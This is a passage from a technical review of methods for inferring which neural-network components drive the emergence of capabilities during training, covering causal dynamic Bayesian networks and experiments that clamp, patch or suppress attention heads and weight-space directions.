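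As expected, the model that generated the data did best. The perfect intervention with a fixed effect was nearly as good in every case, which makes it a reasonable default when nobody knows exactly how an intervention works. Simple correlations did much worse than any of the causal networks. Even the correct model made many mistakes, although the simulation had no weak influences to detect (all true coefficients were between 0.5 and 1 in size).

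The real data came from two breast cancer cell lines, AU565 and BT474, with the same four conditions and 32 observations of each of the 48 proteins. The true graph was unknown, so Spencer and colleagues used the effects of the drugs to evaluate the estimated graph. For each inhibited protein, a statistical test identified the proteins whose levels changed under the drug. These should be its descendants in the graph, meaning the proteins it reaches through a chain of arrows. Spencer and colleagues then checked how well the descendants in the estimated graph matched this list as they varied the probability threshold for including an arrow.

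They summarised the match by the area under the ROC curve, which plots true positives against false positives. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. Combined over both drugs and both cell lines, the fixed-effect model reached 0.830 and the perfect intervention model with a fixed effect reached 0.823. The same network without an intervention model did poorly, so the gain came from modelling the drug interventions correctly rather than from the regressions or the prior.

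These figures measure agreement with data that the method had already used. Spencer and colleagues had too few observations to estimate a network without the drug experiments, so they call the result an assessment of "causal fit" rather than a validation of the causal links. The list of affected proteins is also imperfect, because a test at the 5 per cent level would flag two or three of 48 proteins even if a drug did nothing. The main analysis also used existing biological knowledge, multiplying a candidate graph's prior probability by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, for each difference from a graph of known protein interactions.

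No comparable map exists for components in training. Layer order does not provide one, because it does not rule out any of the arrows between checkpoints. A late head cannot feed an early head within a forward pass, but the gradients that train the early head pass back through the later layers, so the late head can influence how the early one develops.

### From proteins to components

The parts of the protein experiment have fairly natural counterparts in a training run.

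| Protein experiment | Model in training |
|---|---|
| Protein | Component, such as an attention head |
| Measured protein level | Ablation effect or attention score at a checkpoint |
| Inhibitor | Ablation or clamp that stays in force during training |
| Time point | Checkpoint |
| Experimental condition | Training run |
| Cell line | Model size or architecture |

The task score enters the graph as one more variable, and the arrows into it matter most. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) provides an example of the component series that would also go in, following three heads in layer 7 of a language model on one task. The first contributes early, the second is prominent at step 3,000, and the third still contributes at the final checkpoint. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improves the model's score. Ablation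 effects can therefore be negative, so we can't take their logarithms as Spencer and colleagues did with protein levels. Logarithms would have helped because they turn a product, such as the output ab of the two-weight model, into a sum that a linear regression can represent.

The type of intervention also depends on which variable is measured. If a researcher replaces a head's output with zero throughout training but records its attention pattern, the pattern can still be measured but no longer affects anything, as with an inhibited kinase. If the researcher records the output instead, fixing it at zero resembles a gene knockout. The constant bias that Baherwani and colleagues added to attention scores is closer to a fixed effect of the "in" type, because the heads still computed their own scores.

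The method assumes that an intervention lasts for the whole time course, but ablations at saved checkpoints don't affect the training run. Suppose a researcher ablated a at each checkpoint of the two-weight model and labelled the results "a inhibited". The values of b would be the same with and without the ablation, so the estimated effect of a on b would be zero. This would count against an arrow from a to b, even though b cannot grow when a stays at 0 during training.

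Ablation effects at saved checkpoints can still serve as the measured variables, but "inhibited" has to refer to an intervention on the training run. Even then, the measurements may not distinguish the components. In the two-weight model, the ablation series for a and b are identical, so {a} and {b} have the same marginal likelihood as parent sets of any third variable. The formula is undefined for the set {a, b}, because a regression on two identical columns has no unique solution.

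The other mismatch comes from gradient descent. Let h(w) be the output of a head with weights w, and let the rest of the network receive z = m · h(w), where m is 1 normally and 0 under ablation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂w = m · (∂L/∂z) · (∂h/∂w)

When m is 0, the gradient is also 0, so the head stops learning as well as contributing, though weight decay (a common rule that pulls weights towards zero) may still shrink its weights. The head also stops learning if a researcher fixes its output at any other constant. An inhibited kinase, by contrast, can still respond to the proteins that act on it.

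Ablating a head during training therefore cuts the arrows both into and out of it. The equations can represent both cuts, but runs with that head clamped contain no information about what makes it develop. In the four-run design, only the normal run and the run with B clamped, half the data, would provide evidence about the parents of head A.

Gentler interventions avoid part of this problem. Clamping only the attention pattern stops the query and key matrices from learning but lets the value and output matrices keep learning. Multiplying the head's output by 0.1 instead of 0 lets gradients reach all its weights, and would correspond to a mechanism change. But training might then increase the head's output and undo the reduction. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, makes this easier because it divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels the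 factor of 0.1 in the gradients.

### The size of the search

Spencer and colleagues keep the calculation exact by limiting the number of parents that a variable may have. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. With up to three parents per variable, the number of sets to evaluate is

1 + 144 + 10,296 + 487,344 = 497,785

That makes about 72 million small regressions for the 144 heads, which a computer can do easily. Allowing a fourth parent raises the number of possible parent sets per variable to 17.7 million, and allowing any number of parents raises it to 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

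A limit of three parents may be enough for a head but is probably too low for a capability. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* also reports a greedy search that added components one at a time until they recovered 80 per cent of the model's performance on the task. The search needed 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at the final step, 143,000. Some of those components may act on the task only through others, but a limit of three would still leave out real influences. With 13 parents, there would be about a billion billion possible sets to choose from among 144 candidates.

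The amount of data is a more serious limit than computing time. Four runs with eight checkpoints each give 32 observations per variable, and only 28 of these have a predecessor. Adding checkpoints between the existing ones helps less than adding the same number of independent observations, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and many components improve together. Repeating each run with several seeds would give more independent information. A shortlist of 12 heads would also help, because it would reduce the number of parent sets from 497,785 to 299.

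Checkpoint spacing also matters because the regression uses the same coefficients for every interval between measurements, however long. In the cancer study, these intervals grew from half an hour to 16 hours. The intervals between Pythia's early checkpoints also grow, doubling until step 512, so the same coefficient would have to describe the effect of one update and of 256 updates. Evenly spaced checkpoints avoid this problem.

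### What later methods add

More recent methods relax some of these restrictions, and their literature uses different names for the interventions. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard intervention as one that entirely removes a variable's dependence on its parents, and a soft intervention as one that changes the dependence but keeps at least part of it.

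One line of work allows for interventions whose targets are unknown. A researcher who clamps a head knows which head it is, but the clamp may also have direct effects elsewhere, as one of the cancer drugs did: it inhibits a second receptor, HER2, as well as EGFR. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *RealTCD*, developed their method for industrial systems, where engineers have records from a fault but may not know which part failed. The method looks for the graph and the list of targets that together maximise

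log-likelihood − λ · (number of arrows) − λ_R · (number of targets)

The constants λ and λ_R set the penalties for an extra arrow and an extra target. Li and colleagues prove that, with small enough penalties and under further conditions, including the absence of hidden common causes, the best solution has the right targets and a graph equivalent to the true one. Their proof builds on their earlier work on temporal causal discovery, which introduced the TECDI method. Thumm and Chen (2026) report in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* that the simulated data for TECDI contain soft interventions and those for RealTCD hard ones, both with linear influences.

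RealTCD also allows arrows between variables at the same time step, which could matter when checkpoints are far apart. If one head triggers the growth of another within 200 updates, and the checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, both changes appear at the same checkpoint, and an arrow from one checkpoint to the next may miss the connection. But arrows within a time step can form loops, which RealTCD forbids. The parents of one variable therefore limit the possible parents of the others, so fitting a separate regression for each variable is no longer enough.

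This restriction makes the search harder even in data without a time dimension. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026) first scores every candidate parent set separately, much as Spencer and colleagues do, and then searches for the best combination without loops. The solver proved that it had found the best combination in 126 of 180 test problems, compared with 34 for a more direct formulation.

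Interventional Granger causality takes another approach to unknown targets. A variable Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future, given everything else in the model. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Flexible Time-windowed Granger Causality Integrating Heterogeneous Interventional Time Series Data*, split the influences in each data set into two parts. In the simplest linear case,

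x(t) = (W₀ + Wₖ) · x(t − 1) + noise

The matrix W₀ contains the influences common to all the data sets, and Wₖ contains the changes specific to data set k. A penalty pushes entries of both towards exactly zero. The nonzero entries of W₀ are the arrows of the graph, and the nonzero entries of Wₖ show which arrows the intervention altered. In training runs, this method could show that clamping one head weakened a second head's influence on a third, without treating everything about the third head as changed.

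The method also works when an intervention begins partway through a time course. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by changing the strengths of some influences at step 200 of 500. With 20 variables and linear influences, the method got 18 of the 400 possible arrows wrong, compared with 65 for the best competitor. With nonlinear influences, it got 23 wrong, compared with 70.

On a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 33 variables, however, the method did little better than reporting no links. Its accuracy was 0.968, the same as a competing method that found none of the true links. Its F1 score, which is high only when a method finds most of the true links and few false ones, was 0.103, and three competing methods scored higher. The plant result may better indicate how the method would perform on a neural network, because the plant's equations don't come from the family the method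 assumes. All the simulated series were also much longer than Pythia's 154 checkpoints.

CAnDOIT allows for hidden common causes. It follows a framework called joint causal inference and adds a variable to the data that records whether an intervention was in force. As Chen and colleagues explain the framework, the researcher stacks the data from all the conditions into one table and adds a column for each intervention, with a 1 in the rows where it applied. An ordinary causal discovery algorithm can then treat each column as another variable. If an intervention's targets are unknown, arrows from its column show what it affected.

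CAnDOIT analyses the combined table with an algorithm that can mark a link as possibly due to an unmeasured cause, so the result may not be a single definite graph. Thumm and Chen note that its simulated interventions are hard, hold one known variable at a constant value, and do not vary over time. The framework also assumes that nothing in the system influences the choice of intervention. This holds if the interventions are planned before training, but not if a researcher decides to clamp a head after seeing it grow unusually fast.

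Developers may alter the data mixture or the learning rate during training without publishing when they did so. *Causal Structure Learning for Latent Intervened Non-stationary Data* (Liu and Kuang, 2023) presents a method for such unrecorded interventions, which estimates both the graph and which observations come from an intervention. Thumm and Chen add interventions that follow a chosen course over time. For example, a clamp on an attention head could replay the outputs or attention patterns the head had at each stage of an ordinary run, instead of fixing them at one value. Their simulator also covers systems that switch between different causal graphs, which is relevant to components whose role changes.

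None of these additions removes the need for data. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) tested a procedure that uses interventions in a time series to find pairs of variables with no influence between them. When the procedure ruled out a dependence, it was right 97.22 per cent of the time. But on average it detected only 6.18 per cent of the true independencies, so a cautious algorithm can leave most of the graph undecided even when what it reports is reliable.

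### Applications to training so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied an interventional time-course method to a series of training checkpoints, though several come close.

The nearest in its statistics is *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025). Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has learned its training examples. The study measures how parts of a tensor network, a type of model that originated in quantum physics, influence each other over successive passes of training. Its measure is transfer entropy:

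TE(X → Y) = I(Y(t + 1); past of X | past of Y)

The right-hand side is the information that X's past provides about Y's next value beyond what Y's own past provides. This is a directed measure between components during training, as the question requires, but it uses only observational data and takes the components in pairs. If a third component drives X first and Y a little later, the transfer entropy from X to Y can be high even though X has no effect on Y.

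Others have applied causal discovery to components without using time courses. *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, from Mechanistic Validity's online collection of tools for testing claims about neural networks, describes a script that estimates a loop-free graph over attention heads and MLP blocks. The script uses one trained model's activations on different prompts, so the graph's arrows concern how components process an input and cannot show how one component led another to develop. The documentation presents the graph as a hypothesis to check by patching.

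Studies of checkpoints usually describe each checkpoint and then compare the descriptions. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) traces which heads and MLP blocks contribute to factual predictions in the language model OLMo-7B and how their roles change during training. It does not estimate influences from one checkpoint to the next. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) orders tasks by the training step at which models learn them and compares this order with which tasks build on others. These dependencies between tasks come from the design of the tasks, and the paper explicitly does not claim that the same dependencies exist inside the model.

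The closest data set comes from Wang's *Training, learning and inference* (2026), a study of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. At successive points in training, Wang switched off four components, individually and in all six possible pairs. Switching off pairs shows whether one component can compensate for another, which switching off single components cannot show. Across 72 weight updates, the component that contributed most to a prediction changed in 228 of more than 1,600 comparisons. Wang also paused parameter or optimizer updates during training, which delayed the capability by 800 to 1,800 steps.

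Wang connects these results in a graph that records which computation produced which result, but the graph does not estimate how the components influence each other. Estimating those influences with a causal dynamic Bayesian network would require combining measurements like Wang's with training runs that clamp one component at a time.

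## What interventions across and during training have found

Researchers have intervened on saved checkpoints and on training itself, but seldom on both for the same model. Their experiments have tested several different senses in which a component might "drive" a capability.

### Patching attention patterns from just after emergence

Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The models had to repeat a string, complete a word that had already appeared in the text, continue a numbered list, and choose the right name in the sentence about Mary and John.

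In one experiment, researchers copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it. They patched one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the probability of the correct token, and then patched the top-ranked heads together. Patching sixteen heads closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer closed less of it, so the improvement did not come from one head alone.

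Ranking and testing the heads on the same prompt could inflate this result considerably. Suppose a model has 200 heads, and patching each one shifts the score by a random amount unrelated to the task, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shifts are additive, patching 16 heads picked at random would typically move the score by about 4 in either direction, while patching the 16 with the largest positive shifts would raise it by about 30. A large effect from the best 16 heads is therefore weak evidence that all of them do the task.

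The real effects are not random, though. For the repetition task, Baherwani and colleagues ranked the heads of the 410-million-parameter models separately on different prompts. Two lists of 16 heads shared six on average, compared with about 1.5 by chance. The overlap ranged from two to ten heads across the seven models that solved every prompt. Some heads evidently help with the task in general, while others matter only for a particular prompt. Choosing heads on one prompt and patching them on another would measure the inflation directly, and the recovery would probably be smaller, especially in the models with little overlap.

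The reported chance figures imply that excluding attention sinks removed between about a third and two thirds of the model's 384 heads, depending on the seed.

Other studies use controls that would strengthen the result. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares its ablations with four to eight random controls, because a single random draw can move the score by several points. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) copies internal states between two versions of a model. It also copies states for an unchanged input, to measure how much mixing versions is disruptive in itself. A similar control for attention patterns would insert the later checkpoint's patterns for an unrelated prompt of the same length.

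Even a perfectly controlled patch would not show which weights had to change. A head's attention pattern depends on its own query and key matrices and on what earlier heads write to the residual stream. An induction head with fully developed weights would still attend to the wrong places if the previous-token head had not formed. Inserting the attention pattern from a later checkpoint would then raise the score a lot, even though the induction head's own weights did not need to change. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly cautions that even when copying activations between models transfers a capability, the patched component's own parameters may not implement it. A parameter transplant, like the one by Dahiya and Blondin, could test this for each of the 16 heads.

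Patching also doesn't explain why the patterns appeared when they did. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the model needs a long time to find the few relevant tokens among many irrelevant ones. Their evidence comes from artificial tasks where they know which tokens matter. In one, the model reads 16 random bits and has to predict 16 more, each of which depends on whether the sum of three particular input bits is odd or even. A one-layer transformer learned this in sudden jumps, and at one jump two of its heads focused on the three relevant bits at the same time. When each answer depended on eight bits instead of three, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. With every head biased towards the relevant bits, it learned the task in under 1,000.

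Longer inputs also made the search harder, and with 32 input bits the model could learn only the simplest patterns in the time available. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges in a minimal model grows with the square of the context length.

These results make the explanation plausible for language models but do not test it there. In the artificial tasks, the relevant tokens are always at the same positions, whereas an induction head must find a token by its content. Baherwani and colleagues note that content-based patterns may behave differently. They did not add a bias to the 16 heads while a Pythia model was training. Their patching results support "drives" in the sense of identifying what the earlier checkpoint still lacked, but provide little evidence about what made the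 model acquire it.

Researchers have also intervened on language-model training less specifically, by training 160-million-parameter models on nested brackets or cellular automata before any text. These models tended to learn to complete a repeated word earlier, even counting the extra training, but showed no consistent benefit for numbered lists. The comparison used only four seeds, and the extra training changed every component at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one component.

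### Information that a model contains but steering does not affect

A component may contain the information for a task long before it influences the answer. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable from a model's activations. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared what probes could read with the effect of artificially strengthening the same information. The study used four families of tasks and six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000.

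A probe of this type finds a direction w in the activations that separates the two possible answers. At the position and layer where the probe worked best, Xun added a multiple of that direction to the activation a:

a ← a + λw

Here w has length 1 and λ sets the strength of the push. Xun measured how far the push raised the logit of the right answer relative to its best competitor, then compared the effect with pushes of the same size in random directions:

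z = (effect − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

At step 1,000, the probes separated the answers almost perfectly in every model, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own answers were much worse at that point. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.524 on the same scale and reached 0.909 only at the final checkpoint. Steering had no detectable effect (z between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

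Of the remaining five, four were negative, all at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The only positive one was for the largest model at step 8,000, with a z of 2.49, which fell to −0.31 by step 16,000. About two of 48 combinations would fall outside the range by chance, so chance is enough to explain the single positive result. The early negative effects are harder to attribute to chance because, in Xun's full results, z is below zero for all six models at both of the first two checkpoints, though not always significantly.

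The 43 null results do not rule out small effects, especially in the larger models. Xun estimated that the smallest effect the method could resolve rose from 0.004 logits in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016 logits, which changes the odds of the right answer by less than 2 per cent. Every effect in the two largest models was below the method's limit, including the positive result at step 8,000.

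The size of the push relative to normal activations also changed between checkpoints. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that stronger pushes made no difference in the combinations with no detectable effect, which is evidence against the push having been too weak.

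Xun interprets the growth along this direction and the tiny effects of the push as a sign that the model increasingly ignores information it represents more and more strongly. This claim relies on the ratio of the push's effect to the typical size along the direction. When the effect stays near zero and the size grows 57-fold, the ratio shrinks even if the model uses the information in the same way. The safer conclusion is that the best direction for reading a variable was not useful for changing the answer. The model may use the same information along another direction or in several layers at once.

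*Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged internal states between a base model and its fine-tuned version, in a task about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In the language model OLMo 2, exchanging the states at the positions of the text did not transfer the difference between the versions at any of the 12 layers tested. The difference seems to arise when the model uses its representation of the text to make a judgement.

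Xun's results are a reason not to use probe accuracy to measure a component in a causal graph. The probes scored almost 1 at every checkpoint, and a variable that hardly changes cannot explain why a capability appears. The study also found that in one public copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, files labelled as different checkpoints contained identical weights. An independent report found the same weights at every step from 0 to 6,300. Anyone analysing a series of checkpoints should first check that the files differ.

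### Clamping an induction circuit while it forms

One of the earliest interventions on circuit formation changed the architecture. Olsson and colleagues let each attention key include part of the key from the previous position, so the attention computation itself did the work of a previous-token head. Barez and colleagues recount that one-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The need for a previous-token head had evidently been holding the capability back.

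Singh and colleagues introduced clamping to separate the parts of the circuit more finely. They took the idea from optogenetics, which lets neuroscientists control particular neurons with light. Their software can replace any activation during training while gradients still flow correctly through the rest of the network.

Their transformer had two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. It read sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for labels. It then had to give the last character's label, here 0. There were 50 characters and five labels. Each character's label changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise it and had to find it earlier in the sequence.

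At first the model learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, with about 50 per cent accuracy. The loss plateaued, then fell abruptly as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. The model also succeeded on characters and pairs of labels that were not in its training data.

Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous position.
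2. That head copies the content of the previous position into the current one.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. The second-layer head matches its query to the right key, and so attends to the right label.
5. The second-layer head copies that label to the output.

The clamping experiments kept only one second-layer head, Head 3, because a network with this head alone still showed the abrupt drop. They supplied a perfect version of some computations from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. The table lists the experiments in order and splits step 3 by whether the head is reading queries and keys, or values.

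| Computations supplied | Computations left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 5 | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | 2 to 5 | Plateau and drop much as before |
| 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 3 (queries and keys) and 4 | 3 (values) and 5 | Smooth exponential fall |
| 3 (values) and 5 | 1, 2, 3 (queries and keys) and 4 | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
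| 1, 2, 3 (values) and 5 | 3 (queries and keys) and 4 | Close to a smooth exponential fall |

In the product of three vectors described earlier, the loss fell smoothly only when one factor was left to learn, so a smooth curve suggests that the remaining computations behave as one unit. Singh and colleagues inferred three such units, which they call subcircuits: attending to the previous token and copying it forward (steps 1 and 2), matching queries to keys (part of step 3 and all of step 4), and copying the label to the output (the rest of step 3 and all of step 5).

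Clamping showed that copying the label could also delay the whole circuit. Most earlier work had treated this step as easy and concentrated on the first two subcircuits. Having more than 50 different characters in the data slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while having more than five labels made copying take much longer but did not slow matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network. Which subcircuit delays the capability therefore depends on the training data.

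As with the three vectors, intervening on saved checkpoints gave a less clear result. When Singh and colleagues inserted a perfect matching pattern into each checkpoint, the loss still had a plateau and an abrupt drop. This showed that copying develops faster than the other computations, but not that copying would have improved smoothly on its own.

Supplying a correct computation can also slow learning. The network learned much more slowly when the researchers clamped every first-layer head to attend to the previous token than when they clamped only some. In the ordinary network, three of the eight first-layer heads attended to the previous token, while the other five helped the second layer copy labels. Ablating those five in the trained network, with the second layer's attention patterns held fixed, reduced accuracy to 34 per cent. Clamping all eight heads therefore probably prevented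 some of them from learning to help with copying.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations because fixing weights gave inconsistent results. When they fixed the first layer to weights from a trained network and trained a new second layer, it learned much faster if those weights came from a network with the same starting values than if they came from one with a different seed, although all of these first layers worked. Networks can store the same information along different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which directions to read. The same problem could affect parameter transplants between different training runs.

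The single-head runs mentioned earlier also show that no particular second-layer head is necessary. Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different head as the only one in the second layer, and every head learned to solve the task almost perfectly. In the full network after training, Head 3 alone achieved about 98 per cent accuracy, and so did the other heads together.

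Head 3 learned fastest alone and was the strongest in the full network. The order of the other heads was less predictable. Head 1, for example, was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3 may have helped Head 1. Separate runs with single heads cannot measure that influence.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that one component's development can delay another's, but like the attention bias in the artificial tasks, they required knowing the right computations beforehand. The researchers also used the shape of the loss curve to judge whether a set of computations still contained interacting parts, so they could miss an interaction weak enough to leave the curve nearly smooth.

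### Weakening induction heads in a billion-parameter model

An experimenter can also change training so that it no longer rewards developing a component, which requires less knowledge of how the component works. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues did this for induction heads in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), to find out whether the sudden appearance of these heads makes other forms of in-context learning possible, as Olsson and colleagues had suggested.

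In an abstractive task, unlike a copying task, the answer does not appear in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the model should answer "Cairo". It has to infer from the examples that the answer is a capital city, then recall Egypt's capital from its own knowledge.

Şahin and colleagues' method, HAPAX, excludes from the loss every token that completes a repeated pair. If "b c" has already occurred in the text and b appears again followed by c, an induction head could predict the second c. The model still reads that c but is not trained to predict it. Such tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same data for 19,900 steps, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX.

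HAPAX reduced copying without removing it. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy in repeating random strings was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's, and its induction heads were fewer and weaker. Omitting so many tokens from the loss does not explain the difference, because a third model was trained with the same number of tokens omitted at random and still copied well. At step 5,000, its accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model.

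Abstractive learning still emerged, and at about the same time in both models. Average final accuracy over 34 tasks was 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 19.5 per cent for the HAPAX model. When the researchers removed examples that had the same answer as the question, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1 per cent. Part of the ordinary model's success had come from copying answers already in the prompt.

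The experiment also casts doubt on Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This measure jumped in the ordinary model but not in the HAPAX model. The jump also disappeared from the ordinary model when the measure was calculated only for tokens that copying could not predict. The abrupt change therefore mainly reflects copying, and a causal graph that used this measure as its task score would explain only copying.

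In the notation of the background section, HAPAX approximates an intervention that sets induction strength to a low value, and abstractive learning changed little. This counts against a strong arrow between the two but does not rule out a weak one. The HAPAX model still had some induction heads, which may have been enough to help other components develop. The intervention also changed the training signal for every component, because the remaining tokens had more influence on the loss. The main results come from one seed per condition, but the study also included two further seeds and a comparison of larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters, which showed similar trends.

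### Suppressing directions in weight space

Some recent studies intervene on directions in weight space instead of on components. A network with 290,000 weights is a point with 290,000 coordinates in this space, and training moves that point. A direction specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others, so moving along one usually changes many heads and MLP blocks. In their minimal model, Muşat and colleagues proved that training stays within 19 dimensions and found that only three account for the emergence of an induction head.

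Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied the directions involved in grokking. The work centres on a quantity called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training batches matters. Starting from the same weights, the network takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, and separately does the same in the reverse order. If the results are θ_AB and θ_BA, the defect is

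D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where η is the step size, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and the double bars denote length. A large defect means that the gradient changes quickly as the weights move.

In Xu's companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking in all 12 runs that learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). It also rose somewhat on two operations that the network never learned to generalise. Timing alone could not show whether the rise helped cause grokking, so Xu tried to suppress or increase the movements associated with it.

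To suppress them, Xu recorded an ordinary run, found the 16 directions in which the weights had moved most, and trained again with altered gradients:

g → g_in + (1 − s) · g_out

Here g_in is the part of the gradient along the 16 directions, g_out is the rest of the gradient, and s is the suppression strength. To increase the defect, Xu pushed the weights in the direction θ_AB − θ_BA or added noise to the updates. The later paper extended the experiments to SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and to Dyck, where it tracks how deeply brackets are nested.

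| Task | Steps to grokking in ordinary runs | With suppression | With a boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | About 3,200 | 600 to 800 later at s = 0.75, never at s = 1 | No change in 27 runs |
| SCAN | 9,500 to 17,500 | 28,500 with projection, never with a penalty | 8,500 with noise, never after one large push |
| Dyck | About 2,900 | 4,500 with projection, also later with a penalty | 1,500 after one large push, about 40 per cent sooner with noise |

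("Never" means not before the end of the run, and the penalty is a milder method that adds a cost for movement outside the chosen directions.)

Suppressing movement outside the main directions delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks, while boosting it helped in only two. Xu concludes that this movement is necessary for grokking but not always sufficient.

The controls support a narrower conclusion. In modular arithmetic, restricting training completely to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, so the result at full strength shows only that 16 directions are too few. Partial suppression did distinguish the original directions from random ones, since keeping 16 random directions changed the timing of grokking by fewer than 50 steps. But random directions contain almost none of a gradient with 290,000 entries, so reducing everything outside them by 75 per cent shrinks nearly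 the whole gradient by the same factor. The Adam optimizer largely cancels such a change, so the random control hardly altered training. A fairer control would keep 16 other directions that contain as much of the gradient as the original ones.

The companion paper also takes the delay as evidence that grokking requires the 16 learned directions. But the formula leaves movement along those directions intact and reduces it in all others, so the delay suggests that grokking needs movement in the other directions.

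The sizes of the effects on SCAN and Dyck are also uncertain. Xu describes the SCAN run with added noise as 32 per cent faster than the fastest ordinary run, but it took 8,500 steps, only 11 per cent fewer than the ordinary run's 9,500. Xu also reports a 2.3-times slowdown to 28,500 steps, which is three times 9,500. Both figures would fit a baseline of about 12,500 steps. On Dyck, the ordinary runs with three seeds took 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500 steps, a wider spread than the effect of any intervention there. Starting each intervention from the same weights as its ordinary run makes the comparison fairer, but estimating the effects would require many more seeds.

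Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, used stronger controls and a more specific intervention. The method starts with the changes in the weights between successive checkpoints and writes each one as a weighted sum of fixed directions, called modes:

θ(t + 1) − θ(t) = a₁(t)u₁ + a₂(t)u₂ + ...

The vector θ(t) contains all the weights at checkpoint t. Each mode u is a direction of length 1, and its coefficient a(t) is how far the weights moved along it. The method calculates how much the movement along each mode changed the model's outputs. The modes that changed the outputs most are not necessarily those along which the weights moved furthest.

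The main experiment used a one-layer transformer with 13,472 weights and a task similar to induction. Each sequence contained a token followed by its partner, and later the first token appeared again and the model had to give the partner. There were 1,080 possible sequences, of which the model trained on 864. Honarvar trained it once, identified the most influential modes, and trained again from the same starting weights while removing those modes from every gradient:

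g → g − UUᵀg

The columns of U are the suppressed modes, so the weights could not move along them. One control suppressed modes with a similar amount of movement but less influence on the outputs. Another shuffled the entries of the influential modes within each weight matrix, which preserves their size but changes which weights move together. The table gives accuracy after 7,000 steps on the 216 sequences left out of training, averaged over five seeds.

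| Directions suppressed | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement but less influence | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Shuffled versions of the influential modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Accuracy without suppression was 95.7 per cent, so blocking a single direction out of 13,472 prevented most of the learning. The controls show that this effect did not come merely from blocking a lot of movement or from altering the same weight matrices. The optimizer was ordinary gradient descent, so the cancellation that weakens Xu's random control does not occur here.

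Some damage was likely, because Honarvar chose to suppress the modes that had changed the outputs most in the first run. More surprisingly, the network did not learn the task another way before training ended at step 10,000. None of the runs without the influential modes had reached 90 per cent accuracy by then, though they might have with more training. Suppressing five modes did less damage on average than suppressing one or three.

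Neither Xu nor Honarvar identifies the components responsible. Honarvar notes that the method does not assign modes to components or circuits. In Xu's Dyck network, all four heads of the layer examined changed together, which suggests that no single head drove the change. Splitting a mode by component and suppressing only one head's part could connect modes to components. If suppressing that part alone prevented learning, the head would be a candidate driver. If learning failed only when the complete mode was suppressed, the capability would depend on coordinated changes across the network, and a graph with separate heads as its variables would describe it poorly.

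### Combining evidence from checkpoints and training

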